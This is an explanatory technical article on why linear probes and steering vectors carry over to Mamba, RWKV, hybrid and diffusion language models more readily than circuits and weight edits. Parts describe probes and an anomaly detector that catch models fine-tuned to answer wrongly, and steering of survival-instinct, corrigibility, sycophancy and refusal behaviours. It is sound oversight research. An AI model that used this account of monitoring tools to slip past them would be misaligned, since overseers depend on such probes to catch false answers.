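# Why probes and steering vectors carry over to new neural network architectures more readily than circuits and component edits

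## What does it mean for a method to carry over to a new architecture?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Representation-level methods work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes as it processes a text or an image. A researcher looks for a direction in the space of those vectors that tracks a concept such as honesty, then uses it to detect the concept or change the network's behaviour. Mechanism-level methods work on particular parts of the network, such as a few attention heads or the weights of one layer. When researchers have applied both kinds of method to networks of a different design, representation-level methods have often worked after a simple rerun, while mechanism-level methods have often needed rebuilding, though there are exceptions in both cases.

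The pattern matters because researchers hope to use these tools to oversee AI systems, for instance by detecting when a model gives an answer that its activations indicate is false. Nearly all the tools come from work on the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists transferability beyond transformers as an open problem. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested several tools on recurrent networks because they thought future systems might use completely new architectures. That has partly happened as of late 2026, since several of the largest open models mix attention with recurrent layers.

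### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length, often a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In most modern designs a layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and F is the update that layer computes, which may also depend on the vectors at earlier token positions. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus every layer's update. The model's last step turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token.

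Later layers receive only the sum, with no record of which component contributed what. If a researcher adds a vector v at layer l, the layers above receive h(l) + v, just as they would if an earlier layer had added v. This holds for any F, and it is the simplest explanation of why directions carry over well. Paulo and colleagues made the same point about the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the next token from the running vector. They argued that it depends only on "pre-norm" residual blocks, which rescale the input to F but leave the stream unchanged. Modern transformers have such blocks, and so do the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

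The formula guarantees only that a researcher can add or read a direction. Whether a particular direction represents honesty depends on what the model learned in training.

### What fills the layers

In a transformer, F has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. It then gives each position so far a score q·k/√d, where q is the current position's query, k is the key of the position being scored, and d is the length of the query. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and the head writes a weighted average of the values into the stream. The MLP then transforms the vector h at each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function. The model stores keys and values for every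 past token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

Mamba, a state space model, has no attention heads and no MLPs. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, write out its single repeated block, which has two paths. On one path the block projects the vector to twice its width, blends it with the last few tokens through a short convolution, and feeds the result into a recurrent state. On the other path it computes a gate. It multiplies the two results element by element (⊙) and projects the product back to the original width:

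s = SSM(SiLU(conv(U h))), g = SiLU(V h), F(h) = W(s ⊙ g)

U, V and W are weight matrices, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and SSM is the state update. The state is a fixed-size summary of the input so far. The update is "selective", meaning the current input controls how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to write. Mamba cannot directly access a particular earlier token beyond the short reach of the convolution, so it can only use information from further back if the state has retained it.

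RWKV's structure is closer to the transformer's. Its layers alternate a time-mix module, a form of linear attention that stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, with a channel-mix module that is roughly equivalent to an MLP. The state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5.

A fixed-size state saves memory but loses detail, so recurrent models are weak at exact retrieval, such as repeating a value from several paragraphs earlier. Adding a few ordinary attention layers repairs most of this weakness, which is why hybrid models combine both kinds of layer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies two hybrid families, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, and uses "linear attention" for all fixed-state layers, including Mamba's. *Nemotron 3 Super* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes the few attention layers in NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter hybrid as global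 "anchors" that route information over long distances. Sebastian Raschka gives layer counts for many other models in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which covers releases up to late November 2026, and in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, which follows one Chinese model family in detail.

| Hybrid model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 | Zeng and colleagues |
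| Granite-4.0-H | 36 Mamba-2 | 4 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | Raschka |

Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are closely related kinds of linear attention. Nemotron 3 Super has another 40 layers that contain only expert MLPs, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Large models use these designs too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes NVIDIA's larger hybrid, which has 550 billion parameters, and Kimi (2026) announced K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion.

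Some of the newest models also change the residual stream, which is awkward for the explanation above. One change, hyper-connections, gives the model several parallel streams. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, set the new update beside the old one. With n streams stacked as the rows of a matrix X, it becomes

X(l+1) = A X(l) + bᵀ F(c X(l))

where A mixes the streams, c merges them into one vector for the layer to work on, and b spreads the layer's output back across them. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3-Flash both use a version of this. Peng and colleagues warn that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. In the 781-million-parameter model that they trained, two of the four streams responded much more strongly than the others when the researchers swapped in activations from a different prompt. Anyone steering such a model has to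 decide which stream to push. The choice may turn out to be easy: *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) cites work on two smaller models in which the interpretable features gathered in one dominant stream, though it leaves open whether larger models behave the same way.

Kimi K3 instead uses attention residuals. It combines earlier outputs sᵢ using learned weights αᵢ, h = Σ αᵢsᵢ, whereas a standard model adds them equally. The weights come from an attention score. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) classes the ordinary residual stream as lost at the boundaries between blocks of layers, where the original version of this scheme resets it, and proposes a variant that preserves it. A steering vector added in an early block of such a model would reach later blocks scaled by the weights they apply to that block. So representation-level methods also have an architectural requirement,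 which almost every language model met until recently.

### The methods

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that computes a score w·h + b from an activation h. For example, a probe trained on activations from true and false statements gives a truth score for a new statement. If the probe is accurate, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

A steering vector is most often a difference of two averages:

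v = mean(h | trait) − mean(h | no trait)

The researcher adds a multiple of a steering vector v to the residual stream while the model generates text. Paulo and colleagues, following earlier work on transformers, derived v from pairs of multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer chosen. One question was whether the model consented to a change in how it speaks, so adding the resulting vector should make consent more likely, and subtracting it should make consent less likely.

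A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

Activation patching measures what a given activation contributes. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran Mamba on "Michael Jordan professionally played", where the right answer is basketball, and then on the same prompt with Pelé's name. They copied one activation from the Jordan run into the Pelé run and computed

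(p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

where each p is the probability of "basketball". A value of 0 means the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means it restored the original answer completely. Patching can fall on either side of the divide. Copying the whole residual vector works in any model that has one, while copying the output of an attention head requires attention heads.

A layer-localized edit changes a model's weights in one chosen place. ROME, the standard method for editing facts, alters one matrix in one layer so that, for example, a model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". Researchers make comparable edits to image generators by changing the cross-attention weights, which connect the text prompt to the image.

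The two groups of methods differ in which parts of a model their instructions refer to. The instructions for a steering vector refer to a layer number and a residual stream. Those for ROME in a transformer refer to the second matrix of an MLP, and Mamba has no MLP. Representation-level methods also need tuning. Paulo and colleagues tried every layer, found the middle ones most effective in all their models, and reported the strongest effect across layers for each behaviour.

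### Three senses of transfer

Suppose that someone has found a truthfulness direction in a transformer and asks whether it "transfers" to Mamba. The question could mean three things.

Carrying over could mean running the same procedure afresh on a new architecture such as Mamba, which is recipe transfer. Paulo and colleagues took a probing procedure from an earlier study of transformers and used it to compute a new direction from Mamba's activations. They fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a prompt, then trained probes only on prompts featuring "Alice". The probes still tended to pick out the correct answer on Bob prompts.

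Carrying over could also mean taking the transformer's direction and using it inside Mamba. This is result transfer, and it requires much more. If the two models' vectors differ in dimension, the operation is undefined. Even if the dimensions match, the coordinates do not correspond, because nothing in training makes two networks use the same ones. Leaving aside details of normalization, one could rotate a network's entire residual stream, adjust every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore usually run both models on the same texts and fit a map between their activations, such as a Procrustes map, which allows only rotation and reflection. The more freedom the map has, the weaker the evidence that the models already shared the direction.

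The remaining sense is shared structure, where researchers study Mamba without reference to the transformer's direction and find a direction in Mamba that plays the same part. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) made a general comparison of this kind using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features without labels for what to look for. It reported near-complete alignment between Mamba's features and those of Pythia, a transformer. The paper acknowledges that Pythia's larger dictionary (32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288) gave every Mamba feature more candidates to match and may have inflated the result.

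Evidence that a method carries over in one sense is weak evidence that it carries over in the others. Any two sets of activations have a mean difference, so the steering recipe always returns a vector. If that vector works, then Mamba encodes the trait roughly linearly, but the encoding need not resemble the transformer's in any other respect. A recipe can also fail when the two architectures share the relevant structure. For example, a search for attention heads will find none in Mamba, even if Mamba carries out the same computation as those heads.

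Judging recipe transfer also requires deciding how much a method can be adapted and still count as the same recipe. To run ROME on Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues had to choose among three candidate matrices in each block, and they tested all three. One could call this either the old method with a new setting or a rebuilt method, and which description one chooses affects how strong the overall contrast looks. Their own answer to whether transformer tools generalize was a qualified yes, and they said Mamba's design makes it difficult to patch specific attention paths.

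Result transfer is also possible for components, which is the most direct challenge to the idea that they do not carry over. Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the value paired with one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, a block of three linear-attention layers builds the query that a later attention layer uses to look up the answer. When the researchers copied this block's output at the final token from a prompt about a different key, the model gave that prompt's answer in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. They then replaced Granite's corresponding Mamba-2 blocks with Qwen's Gated DeltaNet blocks, and retrieval accuracy recovered to between 0.92 and 0.94 without any update to either model's weights. This shows a working component moving between two recurrent designs from separately trained model families, but the task is artificial and both models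 have attention layers to do the lookup, so it is some way from moving a circuit out of a pure transformer into Mamba.

### Three kinds of new architecture

A "new architecture" can differ from the old one slightly or substantially. The smallest change is a move to another transformer family. The new model still has attention heads and MLPs, so researchers can reuse the procedure for finding a circuit. They may have to find the circuit again, though, because heads with the same number in different models don't correspond to each other. Success across transformer families is evidence that a finding isn't specific to one model, but it doesn't show whether the method depends on attention.

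Barez and colleagues point out that in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many MLPs, patching one activation can change which experts later layers select, which makes the patch's effect harder to measure. According to Raschka's catalogue, GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token, so an edit to the weights of one of those layers takes effect at two depths. Steering vectors may well be harder to carry over to a transformer with four residual streams than to Mamba, even though Mamba differs more from a standard transformer.

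Changing how a network mixes tokens, from attention to recurrence, is the most informative test of the claimed pattern because it removes the attention heads but usually keeps the residual stream. The evidence is best when the models differ in little else, since a gap between models that also differ in training data could come from the data or the architecture. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same dataset. Olmo Hybrid, released in 2026, and the transformer Olmo 3 7B are a closer match. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes them as almost identical apart from their architecture.

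The last kind of change is to the training objective. Diffusion models learn to remove noise step by step, and many use a transformer to do it, so their architecture may not be new. Researchers still tend to discuss them alongside Mamba because so many of the tools depend on next-token prediction. Many studies score an intervention by its effect on the next token, but a diffusion language model fills in several positions at once over repeated passes. Image generators also produce pictures instead of text and take their instructions from a text encoder, and the newer ones have replaced cross-attention with joint attention over text and image. When a method fails on an image generator, researchers can't tell from the failure alone which difference caused it.

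## Do probes and steering vectors work when recomputed outside the transformer?

Paulo and colleagues found that steering works in recurrent networks with no change to the method, as they had expected. For many behaviours the effects were somewhat smaller than in transformers of similar size, although the researchers had thought that recurrent networks might be easier to steer because of their compressed state.

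### Steering Mamba and RWKV

The test used contrastive activation addition (the difference-of-averages recipe) and questions from earlier work on a transformer. The questions cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. The researchers averaged activations at the letter of the chosen answer, A or B.

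The researchers compared two pairs of models. Mamba 2.8b and the transformer BTLM-3b were pretrained on the same data, and the researchers fine-tuned both on the same chat dataset. They gave RWKV-v5 7b the same fine-tuning and compared it with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained as a chat model. The Mamba and BTLM pair therefore better isolates the effect of architecture.

The largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15, in the probability of the survival-instinct answer. The largest in BTLM was about 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal. Among the larger models, RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours but more predictably, because a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger effect in Llama 2.

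The method's effect is probably smaller than these figures in all four models, because each figure is the strongest effect at any layer. Taking the strongest effect across dozens of layers produces an apparent effect even from noise, and the comparison did not include a random-vector baseline. But positive and negative multipliers pushed RWKV in consistent directions across layers, which noise would not do. The failure on sycophancy also appeared in BTLM, so recurrence is unlikely to be the cause.

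### Steering the recurrent state

Recurrent models offer a second place to intervene. In simplified form, the state after token t is

s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the input to the recurrent part of the layer, A(t) sets how much of the old state to keep, and B(t) sets what to write. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector from the state in the same way as from the residual stream.

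A change to the state can last beyond the token where it is made. If a researcher adds u at token t and everything else stays the same, the state k tokens later still differs by A(t+k)···A(t+1)u. So the researchers could add a state vector once, just before the reply, whereas residual steering adds its vector at every generated token. For example, they took the state after "Use French", subtracted the state after "Write in English", and added half the difference to RWKV's state. The model then told a story in French about dogs. They chose this example as an illustration and didn't measure how often such edits succeed.

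On the multiple-choice questions, state steering shifted the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with residual steering usually helped slightly more than either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers suggested that this is because residual steering already changes the state. This follows from the formula, since a vector added to the residual stream changes x(t), the input to the layers above, and those layers write the changed input into their states.

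Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, returned to the question with three generations of Mamba and the hybrid Nemotron 3.5. Instead of averaging examples, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool from earlier work on transformers. It averages the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier activation, and from these it gives each word in the vocabulary a direction. They computed such directions for the state as well as the residual stream. To replace one concept with another, they changed an activation x to

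x + |x·a|(b − a)

where a is the direction of the current concept and b that of the new one, both of length one. They applied the edit to residual stream and state together, and counted a success if the new word entered the model's five likeliest next words. That happened in 333 of 335 trials on Mamba-2 and all 621 on Nemotron 3.5. In the transformer Pythia, which has only a residual stream to edit, it happened in 298 of 399.

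Getting a model to use the new concept was much harder. After an edit from Brazil to Mexico, a model that is working out the country's language should answer "Spanish". On Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the right answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both the state and the residual stream produced none. Overlap between the two edits would explain why their joint effect was smaller than the sum, but not why it was zero. The combined edit may be too strong, since this kind of edit often made models output the edited concept itself ("Mexico") instead of the answer. With an older version of the edit, which omits the absolute value, Wang and Reid counted 3 successes for the residual stream, 12 for the state and 14 for both, which is almost the sum. Whether the two sites work together thus depends on the exact form of the edit, and the recipe for a transformer does not cover this.

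### Reading predictions with the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the vector at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W

Here W is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for each token. The tuned lens first applies its trained map, which consists of a matrix A and an offset b for each layer:

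TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's predictions resemble those of the final layer.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses on three sizes of Mamba and on RWKV-v4 3b. They measured each lens's perplexity, which is low when the lens gives the true next token a high probability. As in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

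Mamba's early layers gave worse predictions than RWKV's, probably because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. An early vector has changed little since the input, so it decodes as the input token. Transformers can also be built with a shared matrix, so recurrence is probably not the reason for the difference.

A lens that predicts the next token well can still miss what a model is working out. Wang and Reid tested lenses on prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying Seattle from a mention of the Space Needle, and scored how highly each lens ranked the missing concept. The tuned lens beat the logit lens on five of six kinds of task in Pythia but only three in Mamba-2. A lens on Mamba-2's recurrent state beat both on all six. On prompts about the order of arithmetic operations, it scored 0.80 on a scale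 from 0 to 1, against 0.67 for the tuned lens. Its score fell to 0.16 when the researchers shuffled the state's coordinates. So a method that reads only the residual stream still runs on Mamba, but it can miss information in the recurrent state.

The logit lens worked poorly in one small hybrid model. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) used it to look for words related to a persona in the middle layers of two Qwen models. In Qwen3-0.6B, which uses only attention, the words had an average rank of about 6,000 in the vocabulary. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid that also has recurrent layers, the average rank was about 147,500, no better than noise. Measuring the angle between the activation and each word's direction worked in both models. The models also differ in generation and size, so the recurrent layers may not be the cause.

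A lens can also fail in models that keep attention. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied transformers that run the same layers several times. The linear maps behind the lens failed at the boundaries between loops in the Ouro model and beyond about two repetitions in the Huginn model.

### Probes on models trained to answer wrongly

The Alice and Bob experiments on "quirky" models are closest to how safety researchers want to use probes. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies each of Mamba and BTLM, one for each task in a set ranging from capital cities to arithmetic. In the hardest test, they trained probes on easy Alice questions and applied them to hard Bob questions, which the models had learned to answer wrongly. The probes therefore had to work despite both the switch from Alice to Bob and the harder questions, as they would if people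 could check a model's answers only on simple problems.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct statement above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0. Averaged over the tasks, the probing methods scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. The paper's summary lists one BTLM method at 0.52, but that method's scores on the separate tasks average 0.71, so Mamba's lead is smaller than it appears in the summary. The simplest method, the difference between class averages, did best on both models.

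Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On sentiment, every method scored 0.97 or 0.98 on Mamba when trained on easy Alice questions. On modular arithmetic and squaring, the probes were close to guessing. This is unsurprising for modular arithmetic, because the fine-tuned Mamba scored only 0.59 on hard Alice questions and so had little knowledge for a probe to find. On squaring, however, the model scored 0.77 and the probes still found almost nothing.

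The methods' weaknesses also carried over. Contrast-consistent search looks for a truth direction without labels, by requiring opposite scores for a statement and its negation. When the researchers trained it on a mixture of all the contexts, it fell to 0.54 on both Mamba and BTLM.

They also built an alarm for cases where the model might be answering as Bob. They collected the probe scores from every layer into one vector x, fitted a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the easy Alice examples, and measured how unusual each new example was:

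d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This detector separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM, so the transformer had a small advantage here.

### Hybrid models

Paulo and colleagues left out hybrids because they wanted to study purely recurrent models. More recent work has tested hybrids, sometimes without emphasizing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) applied the same procedure to two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and to the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Before running the experiment, they chose a layer 44 per cent of the way through each model. In Qwen3.5, three recurrent layers precede each attention layer (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026), and the chosen layer is recurrent.

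The study compared a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes, Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. With a very large λ, w is the ordinary steering vector. With a smaller λ, it discounts dimensions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which usually makes a better probe.

The hybrid behaved like the transformers. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in all three models. In each model, the best steering direction was closer to Δμ than the best probing direction was. In the quirky-model experiments, the difference of averages made the best probe, possibly because an adjustment based on Σ exploits patterns that disappear when the questions change. Sadeghi and Becker's tests would not have shown this, because their questions were much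 like those used to compute the directions.

They also steered the models towards answering "I don't know". On questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share of these replies by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The increase in Qwen, the hybrid, falls between those in the two transformers, so this experiment provides no evidence that recurrent layers make steering harder. However, the comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three models, which also differ in size and training data.

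Steering a hybrid model requires choosing which layers to steer. In Zamba2, which combines Mamba-2 layers with shared attention layers, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a much larger effect at the outputs of the Mamba layers than at the outputs of the attention layers. A researcher who followed transformer practice and tested only the attention layers would have concluded that the method hardly worked.

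### Scaling activations instead of adding a vector

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used "steering" in a different sense. They multiplied selected activations by a constant to improve general performance, without contrasting two behaviours.

They first looked for a bottleneck in Mamba-130M by splitting its weights into many sparsely used parts and measuring how widely each layer spread its activity over them. Layer 20 stood out, and within it they selected 668 of 768 "subspaces" that responded strongly to Δ, the quantity that controls how far new input overwrites Mamba's state. They then set each selected subspace to zero in turn. For 435 of them, this lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2 per cent, and they multiplied these by five. They doubled another 155 whose removal made little difference.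 The bottleneck is broad, since these two groups make up about three-quarters of the 768 subspaces.

The paper reports average gains of 8.27 per cent across seven models and six benchmarks, 23.0 per cent when cases with no improvement are left out, and 23.32 per cent for Mamba alone. The 8.27 per cent figure is the fairest summary because it includes the cases where steering did not help. The Mamba average is hard to interpret because it is higher than the largest gain the paper gives for Mamba on any benchmark, 17.5 per cent. The paper may have mixed relative gains with percentage points. The seven models include Mamba, a version of Mamba that was already steered, and a redesigned Mamba that the researchers trained themselves, so they are far from seven independent tests.

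In a check on the choice of target, steering the selected subspaces at layer 20 left Mamba's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, unchanged at 72.5 per cent. Steering neighbouring layers lowered the score to between 59 and 69 per cent, and steering random subspaces within layer 20 lowered it to 67. The lack of improvement from the selected target conflicts with the gain on IFEval that Mohan and colleagues report elsewhere. Steering also helped larger models less. On RULER, a test of long-context tasks, it raised the average by 5.8 points for the 130-million-parameter Mamba but by less than 2 points for the versions with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

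This is some evidence that researchers can improve a state space model by changing its activations. We can't infer much from it about whether a method developed for transformers carries over, because the procedure relies on Δ, a part of Mamba that transformers lack.

### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start with blank tokens and fill them in over many passes. They are usually transformers, so experiments on them mainly test whether probes and steering vectors still work under a different training objective. Attention also differs, because each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones.

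That second change affects where a researcher can find a steering vector. In an ordinary language model, the tokens before an instruction contain no information about it. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found that in diffusion models, a direction taken from those earlier tokens worked about as well as one taken from the end of the prompt. The vector had most of its effect during the first few passes.

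Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) made a broader comparison in *Steering Without Breaking*. They steered sentiment, topic and style in four diffusion models, using contrastive vectors, the directions of trained probes, and features from sparse autoencoders. A separate classifier then scored how strongly the text showed the intended attribute. The table shows the classifier's average confidence, in per cent, when the researchers steered one attribute with the same strength at every pass.

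| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive vector | Probe direction | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM (124 million parameters) | 34 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| SEDD (124 million) | 33 | 97 | 93 | 98 |
| DREAM (7 billion) | 31 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| LLaDA (8 billion) | 35 | 53 | 45 | 95 |

Contrastive steering vectors worked well on SEDD and DREAM, but on MDLM they made the text much less fluent, and its perplexity, measured with another language model, rose from 46 to 309. On LLaDA they had little effect, but the text stayed almost as fluent as before, so stronger steering might have worked. Sparse autoencoders gave more reliable control, but on LLaDA and DREAM they reduced fluency more than the contrastive vectors did.

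MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data and differ in their loss function, yet the same recipe raised SEDD's perplexity only from 48 to 73. The training objective alone can therefore determine whether a steering vector works.

Diffusion models also let researchers choose when to steer, a setting that ordinary language models don't have. In MDLM, half of the topic signal had formed within the first 2 per cent of the passes, and half of the sentiment signal within the first 23 per cent. In DREAM, the topic signal formed in the final quarter, perhaps because its developers initialized it from an ordinary language model. Zhou and colleagues steered most strongly during the passes where each attribute was forming. At equal levels of control, this gave better text than constant steering in 82 per cent of comparisons.

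### What researchers adjusted, and how weak some effects were

None of the contrastive methods worked without tuning. The table shows the main choices.

| Study | Source of the direction | Where researchers applied it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Answer letter, every layer | Every generated token, best layer reported | Multipliers from about −3 to 3 |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Last token, layer fixed in advance | Same layer, from the last prompt token onward | Push of about 10% of the activation's length, or 1% for Gemma |
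| Zhao | Last token of a persona description, middle layer | Middle layer | 0.7, within a usable range of 0.3 to 1.0 |
| Shnaidman and colleagues | One layer and token, chosen on validation prompts | Every layer, token and pass | Removed the whole component along the direction |

Most of these adjustments are also needed when moving between transformers. Sadeghi and Becker had to cut the strength tenfold only for Gemma, a transformer, because its activations were far larger. The hybrid used the same setting as Llama. The new adjustments come from parts that a standard transformer lacks, such as a recurrent state or a sequence of denoising passes.

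The freedom to tune layers and strengths matters most when effects are small, because a search can then find a result by luck. Zhao used a vector for a concise persona to shorten replies from the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B by about 19 characters out of roughly 200. The effect was statistically clear in the hybrid but not in the pure-attention model. Vectors for other personas, such as "honest" and "skeptical", had 94 to 99 per cent as much effect, so the vector was hardly specific to concision. Raising the strength to 1.5 cut the average reply to 42 characters, but much of the output was fragmented or empty.

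## Can a direction found in one model be used in another?

In the experiments described so far, researchers computed each direction from the activations of the model they wanted to read or steer. Using a direction from one model in another is harder. Copying the direction unchanged fails, but it often keeps much of its effect if researchers first fit a linear map between the two models' activations. Probes have transferred better than steering vectors.

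### Why a plain copy fails

Two models' vectors may differ in length (Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers per token and Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584), and even vectors of equal length use unrelated coordinates. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan compared the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in one model with the same difference in another. The cosine between the two directions was 0.01. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of most of their models, typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the directions looked unrelated.

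Shnaidman and colleagues likewise saw no measurable effect when they copied a direction from a diffusion language model into an autoregressive one without a map between the two models' activations. A plain copy should fail between almost any two separately trained models, including two transformers, so the result is weak evidence for their conclusion that the two architectures represent safety differently.

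### Fitting a map between two models

To build a map, researchers run models A and B on the same texts and record a pair of activations for each, usually at the last token. They then look for a matrix M and an offset b such that

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

This is an affine map. The usual way to fit it is ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large entries in M:

Σ |h_B − M h_A − b|² + α‖M‖²

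Such a map can stretch some directions and flatten others, which makes it accurate but also makes it weaker evidence that the models share anything. Bosco and Srinivasan found that even random directions, once passed through their ridge maps, had a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 with the target model's own harmful-minus-harmless direction. They had fitted the maps on harmful and harmless prompts, so the maps probably learned mostly the difference between the two.

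A Procrustes map removes the freedom to stretch. It minimizes the same squared error over matrices R that satisfy RᵀR = I, which means rotations and reflections. With the centred activations of the two models as the columns of X_A and X_B, the solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

X_B X_Aᵀ = U S Vᵀ, R = U Vᵀ

R preserves all lengths and angles. If it fits well, two prompts are as far apart in model B as in model A. This is a much stronger similarity than an affine map requires, so R is the stricter test of sharing. However, a rotation can carry any single direction onto any other, so success with one concept is most convincing when the texts used to fit R had nothing to do with that concept.

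### Probes and steering vectors travel by different rules

Suppose that a researcher adds a steering vector v to model A's activation. The corresponding activation in B moves from M h_A + b to M(h_A + v) + b, a change of Mv. The offset cancels, so the rule for steering vectors is

v_B = M v_A

A probe works the other way round. To get the score w·h_A from B's activation, one has to translate that activation back into A's coordinates with a reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting gives

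w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

So the probe to use in B is Nᵀw. The constant w·c shifts every score equally and has no effect on AUROC.

A small example shows how much the two rules can differ. Let M = diag(2, 1), so that B doubles A's first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The reverse map is then N = diag(0.5, 1). The direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) if it is a steering vector and (0.5, 1) if it is a probe. In A, the probe (1, 1) scores the activation h_A = (3, 4) as 7. In B, the same activation is (6, 4), and the converted probe (0.5, 1) also scores it as 7. Using (2, 1) as the probe instead would give 16.

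The vectors (2, 1) and (0.5, 1) are 37 degrees apart. If B stretched the first coordinate tenfold instead of twofold, the angle would be 79 degrees, and a researcher who used the steering rule for a probe would read a direction nearly perpendicular to the correct one. For a rotation R, the two rules give the same vector, because the inverse of R is Rᵀ and the transpose of Rᵀ is R.

### From small models to large ones

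The easiest case is a pair of models from the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that an affine map exists between any two models that share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data. Their reasoning is that both models learn the same underlying features and differ only in how they project them into their own activations. In simplified form, with z as the shared features,

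h_A = P_A z + b_A, h_B = P_B z + b_B

If A's projection preserves all the information that B uses, one can recover z from h_A and project it into B. Together, these two steps form an affine map. This condition is hard to meet when A is the smaller model, because A has fewer dimensions in which to store the features.

Researchers transferred steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B using a map fitted on ten million tokens of general text. One transferred vector made the larger model talk about dogs. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, the 9B model's preferences under transferred vectors correlated strongly with its preferences under vectors computed in the 9B model.

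Bello and colleagues computed the carried vector as M v + b, although the offset b should cancel. Keeping it adds the same extra vector to every steering vector, whatever the behaviour, which makes these results harder to interpret.

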